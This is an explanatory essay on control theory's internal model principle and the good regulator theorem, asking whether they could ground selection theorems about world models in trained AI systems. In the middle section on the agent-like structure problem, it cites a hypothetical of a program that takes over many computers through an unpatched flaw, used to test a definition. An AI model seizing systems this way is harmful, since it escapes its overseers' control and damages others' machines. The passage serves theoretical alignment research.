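# The internal model principle as a template for selection theorems about AI

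## Controllers, trained policies and selection theorems

The internal model principle is a result in control theory, the study of how to keep a physical process on a desired course automatically. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in the 1970s. Under the principle, any feedback controller that cancels a class of disturbances exactly, and still does so after small changes in the process it controls, must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate those disturbances, whether or not its designer intended it.

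Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would like results of this form about AI. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their inner workings by hand. If good performance under stated conditions guaranteed that a system holds a model of its surroundings, researchers would know something about its inside before they looked. Control theory and machine learning describe much the same situation in different words.

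### Plant, controller and exosystem

A thermostat measures the temperature of a building, compares it with the setting on the dial, and turns the heating on or off accordingly. Engineers call the building and its heater the *plant*, the thermostat the *controller*, the dial setting the *reference*, and cold weather a *disturbance*. The *error* is the gap between the reference and the measured temperature, and control based on the error is called *error feedback*.

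Cruise control shows more of the machinery. Åström and Murray (2008), in their textbook *Feedback Systems*, model a car whose speed $v$ obeys

$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = F - F_d,$$

where $m$ is the car's mass, $F$ the driving force, and $F_d$ the combined force of gravity, rolling friction and air resistance. The controller subtracts the measured speed from the desired speed to get the error $e$, and sets the throttle $u$ (0 is closed, 1 fully open) by the rule

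$$u(t) = k_p\, e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau ,$$

with $k_p$ and $k_i$ fixed numbers. The $k_p$ term responds to the present error and the integral adds up past error.

The integral lets the controller keep the throttle open when the error is zero. With only the $k_p$ term, set to the textbook's value of 0.5, zero error would mean zero throttle. The car needs a throttle of 0.17 on the flat, so the controller would need a permanent error of about 0.34 metres per second to hold it there. With the integral, the system can settle only at zero error, because any remaining error keeps changing the integral and the throttle with it. In the textbook's simulation, the car meets a slope of 4 degrees and the throttle goes from 0.17 to almost full. The speed drops by less than 1 metre per second and is back at the desired value after 20 seconds, although the controller has no instrument that measures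 slope. It doesn't need a measurement of the car's weight either. In another of the book's simulations, a controller of this kind takes cars of between 1,000 and 3,000 kilograms from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds.

Hills affect the car from outside. Control theorists often model such outside signals, including references, as the output of a process with its own dynamics, called the *exosystem*. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, write $w$ for the outside signals and $\dot w = s(w)$ for the rule for how they change. For a long, even slope, the rule is $\dot w = 0$. A road that rises and falls in regular waves needs a rule that generates a sine wave.

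*Regulation* means keeping the error small despite the exosystem. Bin and colleagues call regulation approximate if the error eventually stays below some bound $\varepsilon$, and asymptotic if the error shrinks to zero. A regulator is robust in the traditional sense if the error still goes to zero when the plant differs slightly from the one its designer assumed. Control theorists of the 1970s called this structurally stable regulation. The definition allows changes to the plant but not to the exosystem's rule $s$. Control theorists treat changes in $s$ as a separate problem, adaptive regulation.

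### Policies and their environments

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from a numerical reward for what it does. Its textbooks start from a setting that some control problems share, as Altair and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The world has two halves, each with an internal state. The environment emits an observation; the other half updates its memory and emits an action; the environment changes in response and emits the next observation. A control theorist would call the environment the plant and the other half the controller. In machine learning, the acting half is usually called the *agent*, and its *policy* is the rule that maps what it has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. The throttle formula above is a policy that an engineer wrote down. A neural network that maps speed readings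 to throttle settings is also a policy, but a training procedure set its parameters, and possibly nobody knows how it arrives at its outputs.

The simplest standard environment is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. These probabilities don't depend on anything that happened before the current state. For the car, the state could be the speed and the slope of the road, and the action could be a throttle setting. Gusts of wind would make the next state random.

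In a fully observed process, the agent receives the whole state. A cruise controller receives the speed but not the slope, so its environment is only *partially observed*. The same speed reading can require different throttle settings at different moments, and a policy needs memory to tell these moments apart. For example, if the speed has been falling with the throttle half open, the car is probably climbing. A *belief state* is a summary of past observations that is sufficient to predict the results of any course of action. For the cruise controller, it might consist of the current speed and a probability for each possible slope.

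*Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable performance on a task. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) normalizes it as $\delta = 1 - V/V^*$, where $V$ is the policy's chance of success and $V^*$ is the best possible chance. A policy that succeeds 72% of the time where 90% is possible has a regret of 0.2. A bound on regret may apply to every task in a family or only to the average over the family, which is a much weaker requirement.

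*Distributional shift* is a change in the process that generates the agent's data. For example, hitching a trailer to a car whose driving policy was trained without one causes a distributional shift, which a control engineer would describe as a change in the plant's parameter $m$.

### Sufficient and necessary models

A classical result shows that an agent in a partially observed environment can act optimally by keeping a belief state and choosing actions based on it. Nayebi points out that such results are constructive. They exhibit one good design, which shows that a model, used correctly, is *sufficient* for good performance. They leave open whether a design with no predictive state could do as well. Showing that a model is *necessary* requires ruling out every design that lacks one.

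That is difficult, and Altair and colleagues give a simple example of why. In their example, a policy for mazes without loops is scored by whether it ever reaches the end. It could succeed by using a map and a route planner, but it could also follow the rule "stay against the left wall", which always succeeds and uses no map.

Look-up tables are a more general problem. A table can pair each possible sequence of observations with an action, and for any policy that performs well over a finite run there is a table that acts identically. Nothing in the table looks like a model or a plan, so a claim that good performance requires a world model needs a further condition to exclude tables. But tables grow quickly with the length of the run. If each observation is a single bit, the table needs $2^{50}$ rows, about a quadrillion, for the fiftieth step alone. Altair and colleagues suggest limiting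 the length of the policy's description, or requiring good performance in a class of environments too wide for any given table to cover.

Control theorists have proved the necessity claim. In *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014) state that a stabilizing feedback controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains a suitable internal model. Engineers use the "if" direction as a recipe, building the model into the controller and then stabilizing the whole loop. The "only if" direction is the valuable one for studying trained systems, because it also covers controllers that nobody designed with a model in mind.

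### Selection theorems

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) calls this sort of result about agents a *selection theorem*, meaning a result about which agent "type signatures" a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. The process could be natural selection, the training of a machine learning model, or competition for profit. In programming, a type signature specifies the kinds of data that a function takes in and returns. Wentworth uses the term more broadly, to cover the components of an agent, what passes between them and the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the low-level system that implements the agent. For world models, he wants to know whether the agent has one, what data structure could represent it, and which things in the world its variables correspond to.

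Wentworth's main illustration is a family of results about agents that face bets, which he calls coherence theorems. If no other strategy would beat the agent's in some outcomes without doing worse in others, then the agent chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. The utility function and the probability distribution are both defined over the outcomes of bets. The theorems do not locate either one inside the agent, because they describe only its choices. Wentworth grants that neither the assumptions nor the resulting type signature is quite right for real agents.

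The coherence theorems don't describe a selection process, and Wentworth's definition of a selection theorem doesn't require one. A theorem can describe all optimal systems, or most of them, without explaining how they are selected. Applying it to a real system then requires the empirical premise that evolution or training actually produces systems of the kind it covers. Even a correct theorem about perfectly optimal agents may therefore imply little about a neural network that is merely good at its task.

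A good selection theorem about world models would hold across neural network architectures, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A reviewer of Wentworth's post compares such a theorem to the lower bound on comparison sorting. Any algorithm that sorts $n$ items by comparing them in pairs needs on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons in the worst case, whatever the hardware or programming style, because it has to distinguish $n!$ possible orderings. Wentworth already counts the good regulator theorem as a selection theorem, though one with holes. That theorem is a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby about the simplest optimal regulators.

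### The agent-like structure problem

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, asked the larger question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), written a year after his post on selection theorems, describes what an answer would have to look like. It starts from a formulation by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a precise statement with a proof. The hoped-for theorem would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small portion of their possible states, then it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as, say, the size of the model grows.

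Wentworth defines a search process as one that takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves it. It need not try every action. A world model is a data structure that represents the world, takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Each must be a module, meaning that, apart from random noise, it interacts with the rest of the system only through a defined interface. He gives no credit for proofs of behavioural equivalence, and names the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem as examples. He also would not accept a proof that assumes an environment with no hidden state, which excludes ordinary Markov decision processes.

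*Behavior versus structure*, a short essay on the same problem, gives the safety reason for insisting on structure even though behaviour is what affects people. Agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, but agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others. Someone who has tested a system on a sample of cases would therefore want to know whether it has agent-like structure or only behaves like an agent on those cases.

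Kwa's version lacked the word "robustly". Wentworth put it back after a commenter, Thane Ruthenis, proposed it, and several would-be counterexamples show why he needs it. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Alex Flint imagines a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over many others through an unpatched flaw in their software. It steers distant parts of the world without a world model or a planner. The example fails as a counterexample because this steering is fragile. As Adam Jermyn replies, it works only until someone patches the flaw, while an agent with a model could find another.

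Flint has another objection that robustness does not remove. He describes an algorithm that starts with some plan, samples candidate world models, scores each by how well it meets the modelling objective, adjusts the plan slightly in light of each one, weighted by its score, and repeats. Flint argues that in the long run this should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first settles its beliefs and then plans, although it will generally need more computation. The algorithm samples and discards thousands of world models, but its memory never holds one that represents its overall beliefs, so it does not contain the module Wentworth is looking for. If Flint is right, no standard of performance can by itself guarantee that an agent separates modelling from planning. Flint suggests that efficiency might, and writes that it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of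 such an algorithm has to separate them.

The problem has not yet been formalized. Altair and colleagues sketch the kind of theorem they hope for: if every policy is run in every environment of some class, and only those that perform well and have short descriptions are kept, then the "degree of agent structure" of the remaining policies approaches its maximum as the runs lengthen and the required performance rises. They don't call this even a conjecture, because they have not yet defined degree of agent structure or most of the other terms.

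The internal model principle has the same outline and comes with a proof, at least for linear systems. It assumes a behaviour, exact regulation that survives small changes in the plant, and derives a structure, a copy of the exosystem's dynamics inside the controller. Robustness is again the condition that rules out controllers that regulate the plant without such a copy. To extend this argument to trained systems, one would have to find a condition on a policy's performance that plays the role of the small changes in the plant, define what counts as a copy inside a neural network, and make the argument work for policies that succeed only approximately, as trained policies nearly always do.

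## What the good regulator theorem proves

The good regulator theorem is a few years older than the internal model principle, and its conclusion sounds broader, but its mathematics is short and supports much less than Conant and Ashby (1970) intended. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they wanted to show that anyone who builds a successful regulator must also build a model, whether or not they mean to. They thought the result also implied that the brain must model its environment, since it regulates its owner's survival.

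### Regulation as low entropy

In the theorem, $S$ is the state of the system, $R$ is the regulator's response, and $Z = \psi(R, S)$ is the outcome, where $\psi$ is a fixed function. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, and the regulator's behaviour is a conditional distribution $p(R \mid S)$, the probability of each response in each state. The note *good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that, in reinforcement learning terms, this distribution is a policy for a single-step decision process.

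Conant and Ashby consider several measures of success, including whether the outcome always falls in some set of good outcomes. They settle on the entropy of the outcome,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log_2 p(z_k),$$

which measures how unpredictable $Z$ is. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if it is a fair coin toss. An optimal regulator is one that makes $H(Z)$ as low as possible. One attraction of this measure is that it works for outcomes that people can classify but not put on a scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

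For example, suppose a building's climate controller has a sensor for the weather outside but no indoor thermometer. Cold, mild and hot days are equally common, and the indoor temperature in degrees Celsius depends on the weather and the controller's response as follows.

| Response | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Off | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Cool | 10 | 15 | 20 |
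| Open the windows | 5 | 20 | 30 |

A controller that heats on cold days, stays off on mild days and cools on hot days keeps the building at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the outcome is zero.

### The proof

Now suppose that the controller picks at random between "off" and "heat" on mild days. The temperature is then 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and 25 degrees with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits.

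The main step of the proof shows that this kind of randomness is never optimal. Entropy is concave, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions has a higher entropy than the average of their two entropies. The random controller is an even mixture of one that always heats on mild days (0.92 bits) and one that always stays off (0 bits). Its entropy is 0.65 bits, above their average of 0.46, so at least one of the two pure controllers must have a lower entropy than the mixture. The same argument applies to any regulator that randomizes, in some state, between responses with different outcomes. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state, which makes $Z$ a function of $S$.

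The response itself can still vary. On mild days "off" and "open the windows" both give 20 degrees, so picking between them at random doesn't change the outcome. Conant and Ashby call such randomness unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator avoids it by using just one of the equivalent responses in each state. This proves the theorem that such a regulator's response is a deterministic function $h$ of the system's state.

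"Simplest" means only "free of needless randomness". It puts no limit on how complicated $h$ can be, so an enormous look-up table qualifies. The theorem also allows optimal regulators that are not models even in this sense, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge, so the word "every" in their title is wrong.

They also comment that $h$ changes when the probabilities of the states change. Suppose the building has only "heat" and "off". No rule can now keep the temperature constant, but on mild days the controller can either stay off, matching the 20 degrees of a heated cold day, or heat, matching the 25 degrees of an unheated hot day. If 60% of days are cold and the rest divide equally between mild and hot, staying off on mild days gives an entropy of 0.72 bits and heating gives 0.97. If 60% of days are hot, the two figures swap, and the optimal regulator heats the building on mild days. This odd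 result for a climate controller comes from using entropy to measure success. A controller that maximized average comfort could choose its response to a mild day regardless of how common hot days are.

### What "model" means in the theorem

Suppose the controller can also run the boiler at full power, which heats the building to 35 degrees in any weather. A controller that always does this produces the same outcome every day, so the outcome has zero entropy. It satisfies both of the theorem's requirements while ignoring the weather completely. Its response is a deterministic function of $S$ only because a constant function counts as one. Alfred Harwood's *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) also notes that a good regulator can give the same response to every state, and concludes that it makes little sense to call such a regulator a model. The overheated building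 also shows that low entropy doesn't make an outcome desirable.

The theorem requires just as little of regulators that do respond to the state. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a regulator which copies its input to its output would count as a model of an arbitrarily complex system. This is because the proof describes the regulator by $p(R \mid S)$, which lets the response depend on the exact state. The theorem therefore leaves out the part most people would call modelling, since a real regulator would have to work out the state from its instruments.

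The theorem also doesn't involve any dynamics. Its definition of a model compares what the regulator and the system do and ignores their internal states. Conant and Ashby discuss a stronger definition, on which one machine models another if their internal states correspond and keep corresponding as both receive inputs. The internal model principle uses a notion of model much closer to this stronger one. Conant and Ashby remark that, with so many definitions available, one could assert almost anything, including their own title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions".

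An ordinary thermostat doesn't fit the theorem's set-up. In the discussion of Harwood's explanation, Richard Kennaway objects that a thermostat senses $Z$, the temperature of the room, and has no access to the disturbances in $S$. Conant and Ashby knew about such controllers but considered them inferior, because an error has to occur before the controller can respond, so some variation in $Z$ always remains. With the cruise controller, the car loses a little speed at first on a steady slope, but the integral term then removes the error. The internal model principle is about controllers of this kind, so the good regulator theorem is not an early version of it, despite the similar slogans.

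*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that holds for every good regulator by changing the definition of a model. It considers an agent with internal states, coupled to an environment, and calls the agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of acceptable joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently as sensor readings arrive. The theorem needs hardly any assumptions, and it applies to agents that sense only part of their surroundings. However, the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation, and a different observer could attribute different ones. They can also be trivial. The controller that always runs the boiler needs only one internal state, so its only "belief" would be that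 the weather could be anything, and inspecting its internals would reveal no model.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator must really contain a model. He separates the system's state $S$ from the regulator's observation $X$, which may reveal $S$ only partly, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. The best response to an observation then depends only on the posterior $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given that observation. A regulator with no needless variation therefore responds identically to any two observations with the same posterior. It behaves like a regulator that computes the posterior and chooses its response from that alone.

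Harwood proves the corresponding result for entropy in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* and stresses that neither version concerns internal structure. A regulator can behave as though it computed the posterior without computing it. The boiler controller also meets the condition that a regulator respond identically to observations with the same posterior, because it responds identically to all observations.

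Wentworth's main result adds a delay. The regulator receives $X$, stores a summary $M$ of it, and loses access to $X$. It then receives a further input $Y$, which determines the game it has to play, and chooses its response from $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth requires optimal play in every game and asks what $M$ looks like if it holds as little information as possible.

Suppose, for example, that there are three kinds of evening sky, and the next day is cold with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 depending on the kind. The regulator sees the sky and stores a summary. Later it is offered a ticket that costs $y$ and pays 1 if the next day is cold. Buying is worthwhile if the probability of cold exceeds $y$.

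If the price is always 0.5, the regulator should buy only after the third kind of sky. One bit of memory is enough, since $M$ can be the same for the 0.2 sky and the 0.4 sky. If the price is sometimes 0.3, the regulator should buy at that price after the 0.4 sky but not after the 0.2 sky. Because the price isn't known in advance, $M$ has to distinguish all three skies.

The general proof shows that a minimal $M$ takes the same value for two observations exactly when they lead to the same posterior. If the posteriors are the same, the best strategy is the same in every game, so a minimal $M$ doesn't distinguish the observations. For the other direction, Wentworth assumes that for any two different posteriors, the set of games includes at least one in which the best play differs. If $M$ were the same for both observations, the regulator would have to play that game identically after either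 one, and one of those plays would be suboptimal, so $M$ must differ when the posteriors do.

That second half depends on having a variety of tasks. Without that variety, $M$ needs to hold only what the available games require, and if the same response is always best, $M$ can be empty. Later theorems about agents that succeed at many goals rely on variety in a similar way. The choice of games matters more than their number. In the ticket example, two prices are enough to distinguish three skies, but a hundred prices between 0.5 and 0.8 would not distinguish the 0.2 sky from the 0.4 sky.

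Wentworth concludes that $M$ has to store exactly the posterior, with some freedom in how to encode it. For example, the regulator could label the three skies $a$, $b$ and $c$, and nobody could read the number 0.4 off the label $b$. The number can be inferred only from how the regulator uses the label. After $b$ it buys at 0.3 and declines at 0.5, so it treats the probability as somewhere between the two. Offers at every possible price would determine the number exactly. The posterior is therefore present in the regulator as a whole, and a researcher who examined only its memory might not recognize it.

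### The remaining assumptions

The repaired theorem assumes optimal play. If two skies gave probabilities of 0.29 and 0.31, a regulator that confused them would lose only 0.01 on a ticket priced at 0.30. The theorem rules out this mistake only for an optimal regulator, so a very good one could still make it.

It also assumes that $M$ is minimal. Without this assumption, a regulator with enough memory could store all of $X$, wait for $Y$, and then work out the best response. It would play every game optimally, and its memory would determine the posterior but not hold it in any separate form. The variety of games alone therefore forces the regulator to keep enough information to work out the posterior, and minimality forces it to discard the rest. Wentworth justifies minimality by supposing that keeping or passing on information takes scarce resources, which is plausible for some systems. But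 training usually rewards a neural network for its performance and penalizes what it stores at most indirectly, so one can't assume minimality there.

The theorem also takes the memory $M$ as given. Anyone applying it to a neural network would first have to find a stage at which the network has lost access to its earlier input and has not yet received its task. The argument doesn't apply to a network that receives its input and its task together, because it has no such stage.

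Finally, the posterior is only over $S$. In the ticket example, $S$ is the next day's weather, so a regulator could satisfy the theorem without representing how one day's weather leads to the next. To use the theorem to show that a regulator must model those dynamics, one would have to include them in $S$ and find games whose best play depends on them.

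## What the internal model principle proves and what perturbation adds

The internal model principle concerns the laws by which signals change over time, which Wentworth's repaired theorem leaves out. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) considers controllers that keep the loop stable and regulate the output exactly, even after small changes in the system's parameters. It shows that any such controller must use feedback of the variable it regulates, and that the feedback loop must contain a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics behind the reference and disturbance signals. "Reduplicated" means that a plant with several outputs may require several copies of the model. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) extends the result to weakly nonlinear systems whose outside signals are constant.

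### The linear regulator problem

The lecture chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* sets up the linear problem in essentially this form:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Dw,\qquad \dot w = Sw,\qquad e = Qw - Cx .$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ the controller's output, $w$ the state of the exosystem and $e$ the error. The capital letters are fixed matrices. A controller that receives only the error has the form

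$$\dot z = Fz + Ge,\qquad u = Hz,$$

where $z$ is its memory. It has to bring the error to zero from every starting state.

The matrix $S$ is the exosystem's law. For a constant signal, $S = 0$. For a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, $w$ has two components, with $\dot w_1 = \omega w_2$ and $\dot w_2 = -\omega w_1$. This law fixes the frequency, but the amplitude and phase depend on the initial value of $w$.

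Once the error is zero, the controller's memory evolves by its own law, $\dot z = Fz$. The controller contains a copy of the exosystem if some part of $z$ then evolves by the law $S$, possibly in different coordinates. Schumacher's *The Algebraic Regulator Problem from the State-Space Point of View* states this condition precisely: $F$, restricted to some subspace that it maps into itself, is similar to the matrix of the signal dynamics. Signals that die away by themselves need no copy, because their effects also die away in any stable loop.

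### A heated room

Suppose it is 0 °C outside, and a room loses heat in proportion to its temperature $x$. A heater supplies $u$ kilowatts, so

$$\dot x = -ax + bu .$$

Let $a$ be 0.5 per hour, let $b$ be 2 degrees per hour per kilowatt, and let the target $r$ be 20 degrees.

An engineer who knows $a$ and $b$ can calculate in advance the heating that keeps the temperature at $r$, which is $u = (a/b)\,r$, or 5 kilowatts. But if the heater is 10% more effective than the engineer thought, $b$ is 2.2 and the room settles at 22 degrees, 10% too high. It stays there because this controller doesn't respond to the error.

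An integrator uses the rule $\dot u = k(r - x)$ instead, with $k$ a positive number. Substituting this into the equation for the room gives

$$\ddot x + a\dot x + bk\,x = bk\,r,$$

which is stable for all positive $a$ and $b$. As with the cruise controller, the system can settle only at zero error. With $b$ at 2.2, the heating settles at about 4.5 kilowatts and the room at exactly 20 degrees. The rule contains neither $a$ nor $b$.

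At zero error the integrator obeys $\dot u = 0$, and the constant target obeys $\dot r = 0$. This shared law is the internal model. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives the same example, the integral term that lets the standard PID controller track targets that jump to a new value and stay there. The model is very small, just a single number that doesn't change by itself.

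### Why changes in the plant force a memory

Measuring $r$ and $x$ separately gives a controller more information than the error alone, but a formula that converts the current measurements into a heating level still can't replace the integrator. Once the room is at the target, both measurements are 20, whether $b$ is 2 or 2.2. But the room needs 5 kilowatts in the first case and about 4.5 in the second. The formula gives the same heating level in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

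The controller's memory must therefore differ between the two cases. If the controller is linear, we can subtract one case from the other. The measurements are the same and cancel, so the difference between the two memories evolves by the controller's law with no input. That difference must produce a constant difference in heating for as long as the room stays at the target. So the controller's law must let some value persist unchanged, as an integrator does.

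This argument excludes a weather-compensated heater, which has a sensor outside and no thermometer indoors, like the climate controller in the discussion of the good regulator theorem. The rule $u = (a/b)(r - d)$, where $d$ is the outdoor temperature, cancels the weather exactly, however $d$ varies. The heater has no memory or model of the weather, and it needs neither as long as $a$ and $b$ are exactly right. Schumacher makes the general point that the internal model principle need not hold if the controller has observations that are independent of the output. With $b$ at 2.2, though, the room is again at 22 degrees on a day when it is 0 °C outside. According to *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking* (González and Antsaklis, 1989), robust regulation is impossible unless the regulated variable can be worked out from the measured ones, so a better formula for the outdoor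 sensor would not help.

Adding ordinary feedback to the precomputed heating makes the error smaller but doesn't remove it. With the rule $u = 0.25\,r + k_p(r - x)$, 0.25 is the engineer's assumed value of $a/b$. When $b$ is 2.2, the room settles at 20.37 degrees if $k_p$ is 1 and at 20.04 if $k_p$ is 10. Wonham describes this as the classical trade-off. Feedback needs a high gain, meaning a strong reaction to small errors, to reduce the final error without an internal model, whereas a moderate gain can bring the error to zero with one.

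A controller that receives only the error generally needs a copy even if the plant never changes. At zero error it receives no information, but it still has to supply 5 kilowatts for a target of 20 degrees and 4 for a target of 16. Only its memory can distinguish the two. Wonham accordingly separates two claims:

- Error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model.
- Structurally stable perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model.

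So structural stability matters most for controllers that receive more than the error, such as the weather-compensated heater. Trained AI policies often receive far more than an error signal. A driving policy, for example, may have a camera that shows the hill ahead. The first claim doesn't apply to such a policy, and a theorem would need some substitute for the changes in the plant.

### Tracking a daily cycle

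Now suppose the occupants want the temperature to swing 2 degrees above and below 20 over each 24-hour day. An integrator can deal with the constant part of this target, which leaves the swing, a sine wave with $\omega \approx 0.26$ per hour. To produce it, the heating must vary by 0.56 kilowatts above and below its average and peak almost two hours before the temperature does.

An integrator with $k = 0.25$ leaves an error that swings by about 0.66 degrees either way. At zero error its output would have to be constant, and the room needs heating that oscillates. The controller therefore needs an oscillator:

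$$\dot z_1 = \omega z_2 + ke,\qquad \dot z_2 = -\omega z_1,\qquad u = z_1 .$$

When $e = 0$, these are the exosystem's equations. The loop is stable for all positive $a$, $b$ and $k$, so the room follows the daily cycle exactly even if $b$ is 2.2. The controller doesn't need the right amplitude and phase in advance, since the error keeps adjusting $z_1$ until the heating is correct.

The oscillator's frequency does have to match the target's. If the target's cycle is 25 hours and the oscillator's is still 24, a permanent error of about 0.05 degrees either way remains.

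### The frequency-domain argument

The reason is easier to see in terms of frequencies. A stable linear system that receives a sine wave eventually produces a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and phase. One can represent the effect of the plant at frequency $\omega$ by a complex number $P(i\omega)$, whose size is the gain in amplitude and whose angle is the shift in phase. Let $K(i\omega)$ be the corresponding number for the controller. The error passes through the controller and then the plant to become the output, so if $R$ and $E$ are the complex amplitudes of the reference and the error,

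$$E = R - P(i\omega)K(i\omega)\,E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{R}{1 + P(i\omega)K(i\omega)} .$$

With a non-zero reference, the error can be zero only if the loop gain $PK$ is infinite at the reference's frequency. A component has infinite gain at a frequency if it can keep producing a signal of that frequency with no input. An integrator can do this at frequency zero, and an oscillator can do it at its own frequency. The heated room has a gain of $b/a = 4$ at frequency zero, so the controller must provide the infinite gain.

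In some systems the plant supplies the internal model. For example, if a pump can add or remove water from a tank, the water level $x$ obeys $\dot x = u$. The rule $u = 0.5(r - x)$ has no memory, but it brings the level exactly to any constant target $r$ because the tank is itself an integrator.

Now suppose the tank has a slight leak, so that $\dot x = -0.01x + u$. Its gain at frequency zero falls from infinity to 100, and with a target of 2 metres the level settles about 4 centimetres too low. González and Antsaklis describe the general pattern, in which the internal model is a property of the plant and controller together if regulation doesn't have to be robust, and of the controller if it does. In the first case, the controller can use whatever structure the plant already has.

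This conclusion depends on which changes the controller has to handle. Francis and Wonham's result covers small perturbations "of specified types". A car's position is the integral of its velocity, and small changes to its mass or friction don't alter that. If those are the only changes the controller has to handle, it can rely on the plant's integrator to track a constant target position.

No controller can track a signal exactly if the plant's gain is zero at the signal's frequency, because nothing the controller does at that frequency reaches the output.

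### How many copies

Suppose a building has two rooms like the one above, each with its own heater and the same constant target of 20 degrees. If both rooms are exactly as the engineer assumed, a single integrator is enough. It can add up the average error of the two rooms and send the same power to both heaters.

If one heater becomes 10% more effective, this controller brings the average to 20 degrees but leaves one room at 20.95 and the other at 19.05. The rooms now need different amounts of heating, and one stored number can't supply both. Two integrators, one for each room, would remove both errors. But if the two heaters always strengthen or weaken together, the rooms still need equal heating and one integrator is enough.

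Laakkonen and Paunonen (2016), in *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain*, turn this into a formula. If a plant has $p$ outputs and the controller must tolerate arbitrary small perturbations, it needs $p$ copies of the exosystem. If it has to tolerate only some class $\mathcal O$ of plants, it may need fewer. Suppose the reference has a component of frequency $\omega_k$ and complex amplitudes $a_k$, one for each output. For plants with as many inputs as outputs and an invertible gain matrix $\tilde P(i\omega_k)$, the minimum number of copies for that component is

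$$\sigma_k = \dim\,\mathrm{span}\{\tilde P(i\omega_k)^{-1}a_k \mid \tilde P \in \mathcal O\}.$$

Each vector in the set is the input that one possible plant needs. The controller needs as many copies as there are linearly independent vectors in the set. Laakkonen and Paunonen apply the result to a laboratory process with five water tanks, where the unknown valve positions define the class of plants.

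The formula shows how much of the internal model comes from the variety of the perturbations. Suppose a plant with fifty outputs can be in only two conditions, its normal one and one particular fault. Two copies are then enough, since two vectors span at most two dimensions. But if the controller must also tolerate arbitrary small changes around each condition, it needs all fifty copies. The choice of games had a similar role in Wentworth's theorem.

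### What the copy describes

The plant's parameters change but the exosystem's law stays fixed, and the internal model is a copy of the exosystem. The outside signals can change only in ways that law allows. In Wonham's formulation, a perturbation may shift the exosystem onto a neighbouring trajectory with the same dynamics. In the heated room, the occupants can change the size or timing of the daily swing but not its period.

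The principle applies even when there are no disturbances. The proof of necessity in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) uses only reference signals, so a controller needs an internal model even if it only has to follow a target.

The copy contains nothing about the plant. The integrator in the heated room contains no information about the insulation or the heater's power. Its designer needs to know only that heating raises the temperature, because with a negative $b$ the same rule would make the loop unstable. A controller can also include a model of its plant. The lecture chapter *Output regulation and internal model principle* builds a controller that runs models of both the plant and the exosystem to estimate their states, and corrects the estimates with the measured error. The plant model helps stabilize the loop there, but the internal model principle doesn't require it.

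This is a serious limitation for a result about AI. A world model in the usual sense predicts what will happen if the system takes some action, and in control theory those consequences belong mostly to the plant. A direct translation of the principle would show that a trained policy contains the law governing the signals that reach it from outside, such as the pattern of hills on a road, but not that it contains a model of how the car responds to the throttle. If the outside signals are constant, the policy could satisfy the translated principle with a stored number.

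The division between plant and exosystem also depends on linearity. Bin and colleagues explain that in nonlinear systems, the plant and the exosystem jointly determine which signals the controller has to reproduce. In one of their examples, an oscillator $w$ of known frequency disturbs the plant through a function $q(w)$. If $q$ is linear, the disturbance is a sine wave and the controller needs one oscillator. If $q$ is slightly curved, the disturbance can contain other frequencies. Squaring a sine wave, for instance, produces a constant and a wave of twice the frequency, and the controller would need a component for each. Bin and colleagues prove that if $q$ can change to any nearby continuous function, no smooth controller with a finite-dimensional memory can guarantee exact regulation. Neural networks and most of their environments are nonlinear, so a theorem about them can't simply adopt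 the condition of exact regulation under arbitrary small changes.

### Comparison with the good regulator theorem

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, write that the internal model principle "in some sense formalises" the claims behind the good regulator slogan. That is a fair account of how the principle relates to the slogan, but the principle differs from the good regulator theorem on almost every point.

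| | Good regulator theorem | Internal model principle (linear version) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of success | Lowest possible entropy of the outcome | Error that shrinks to zero |
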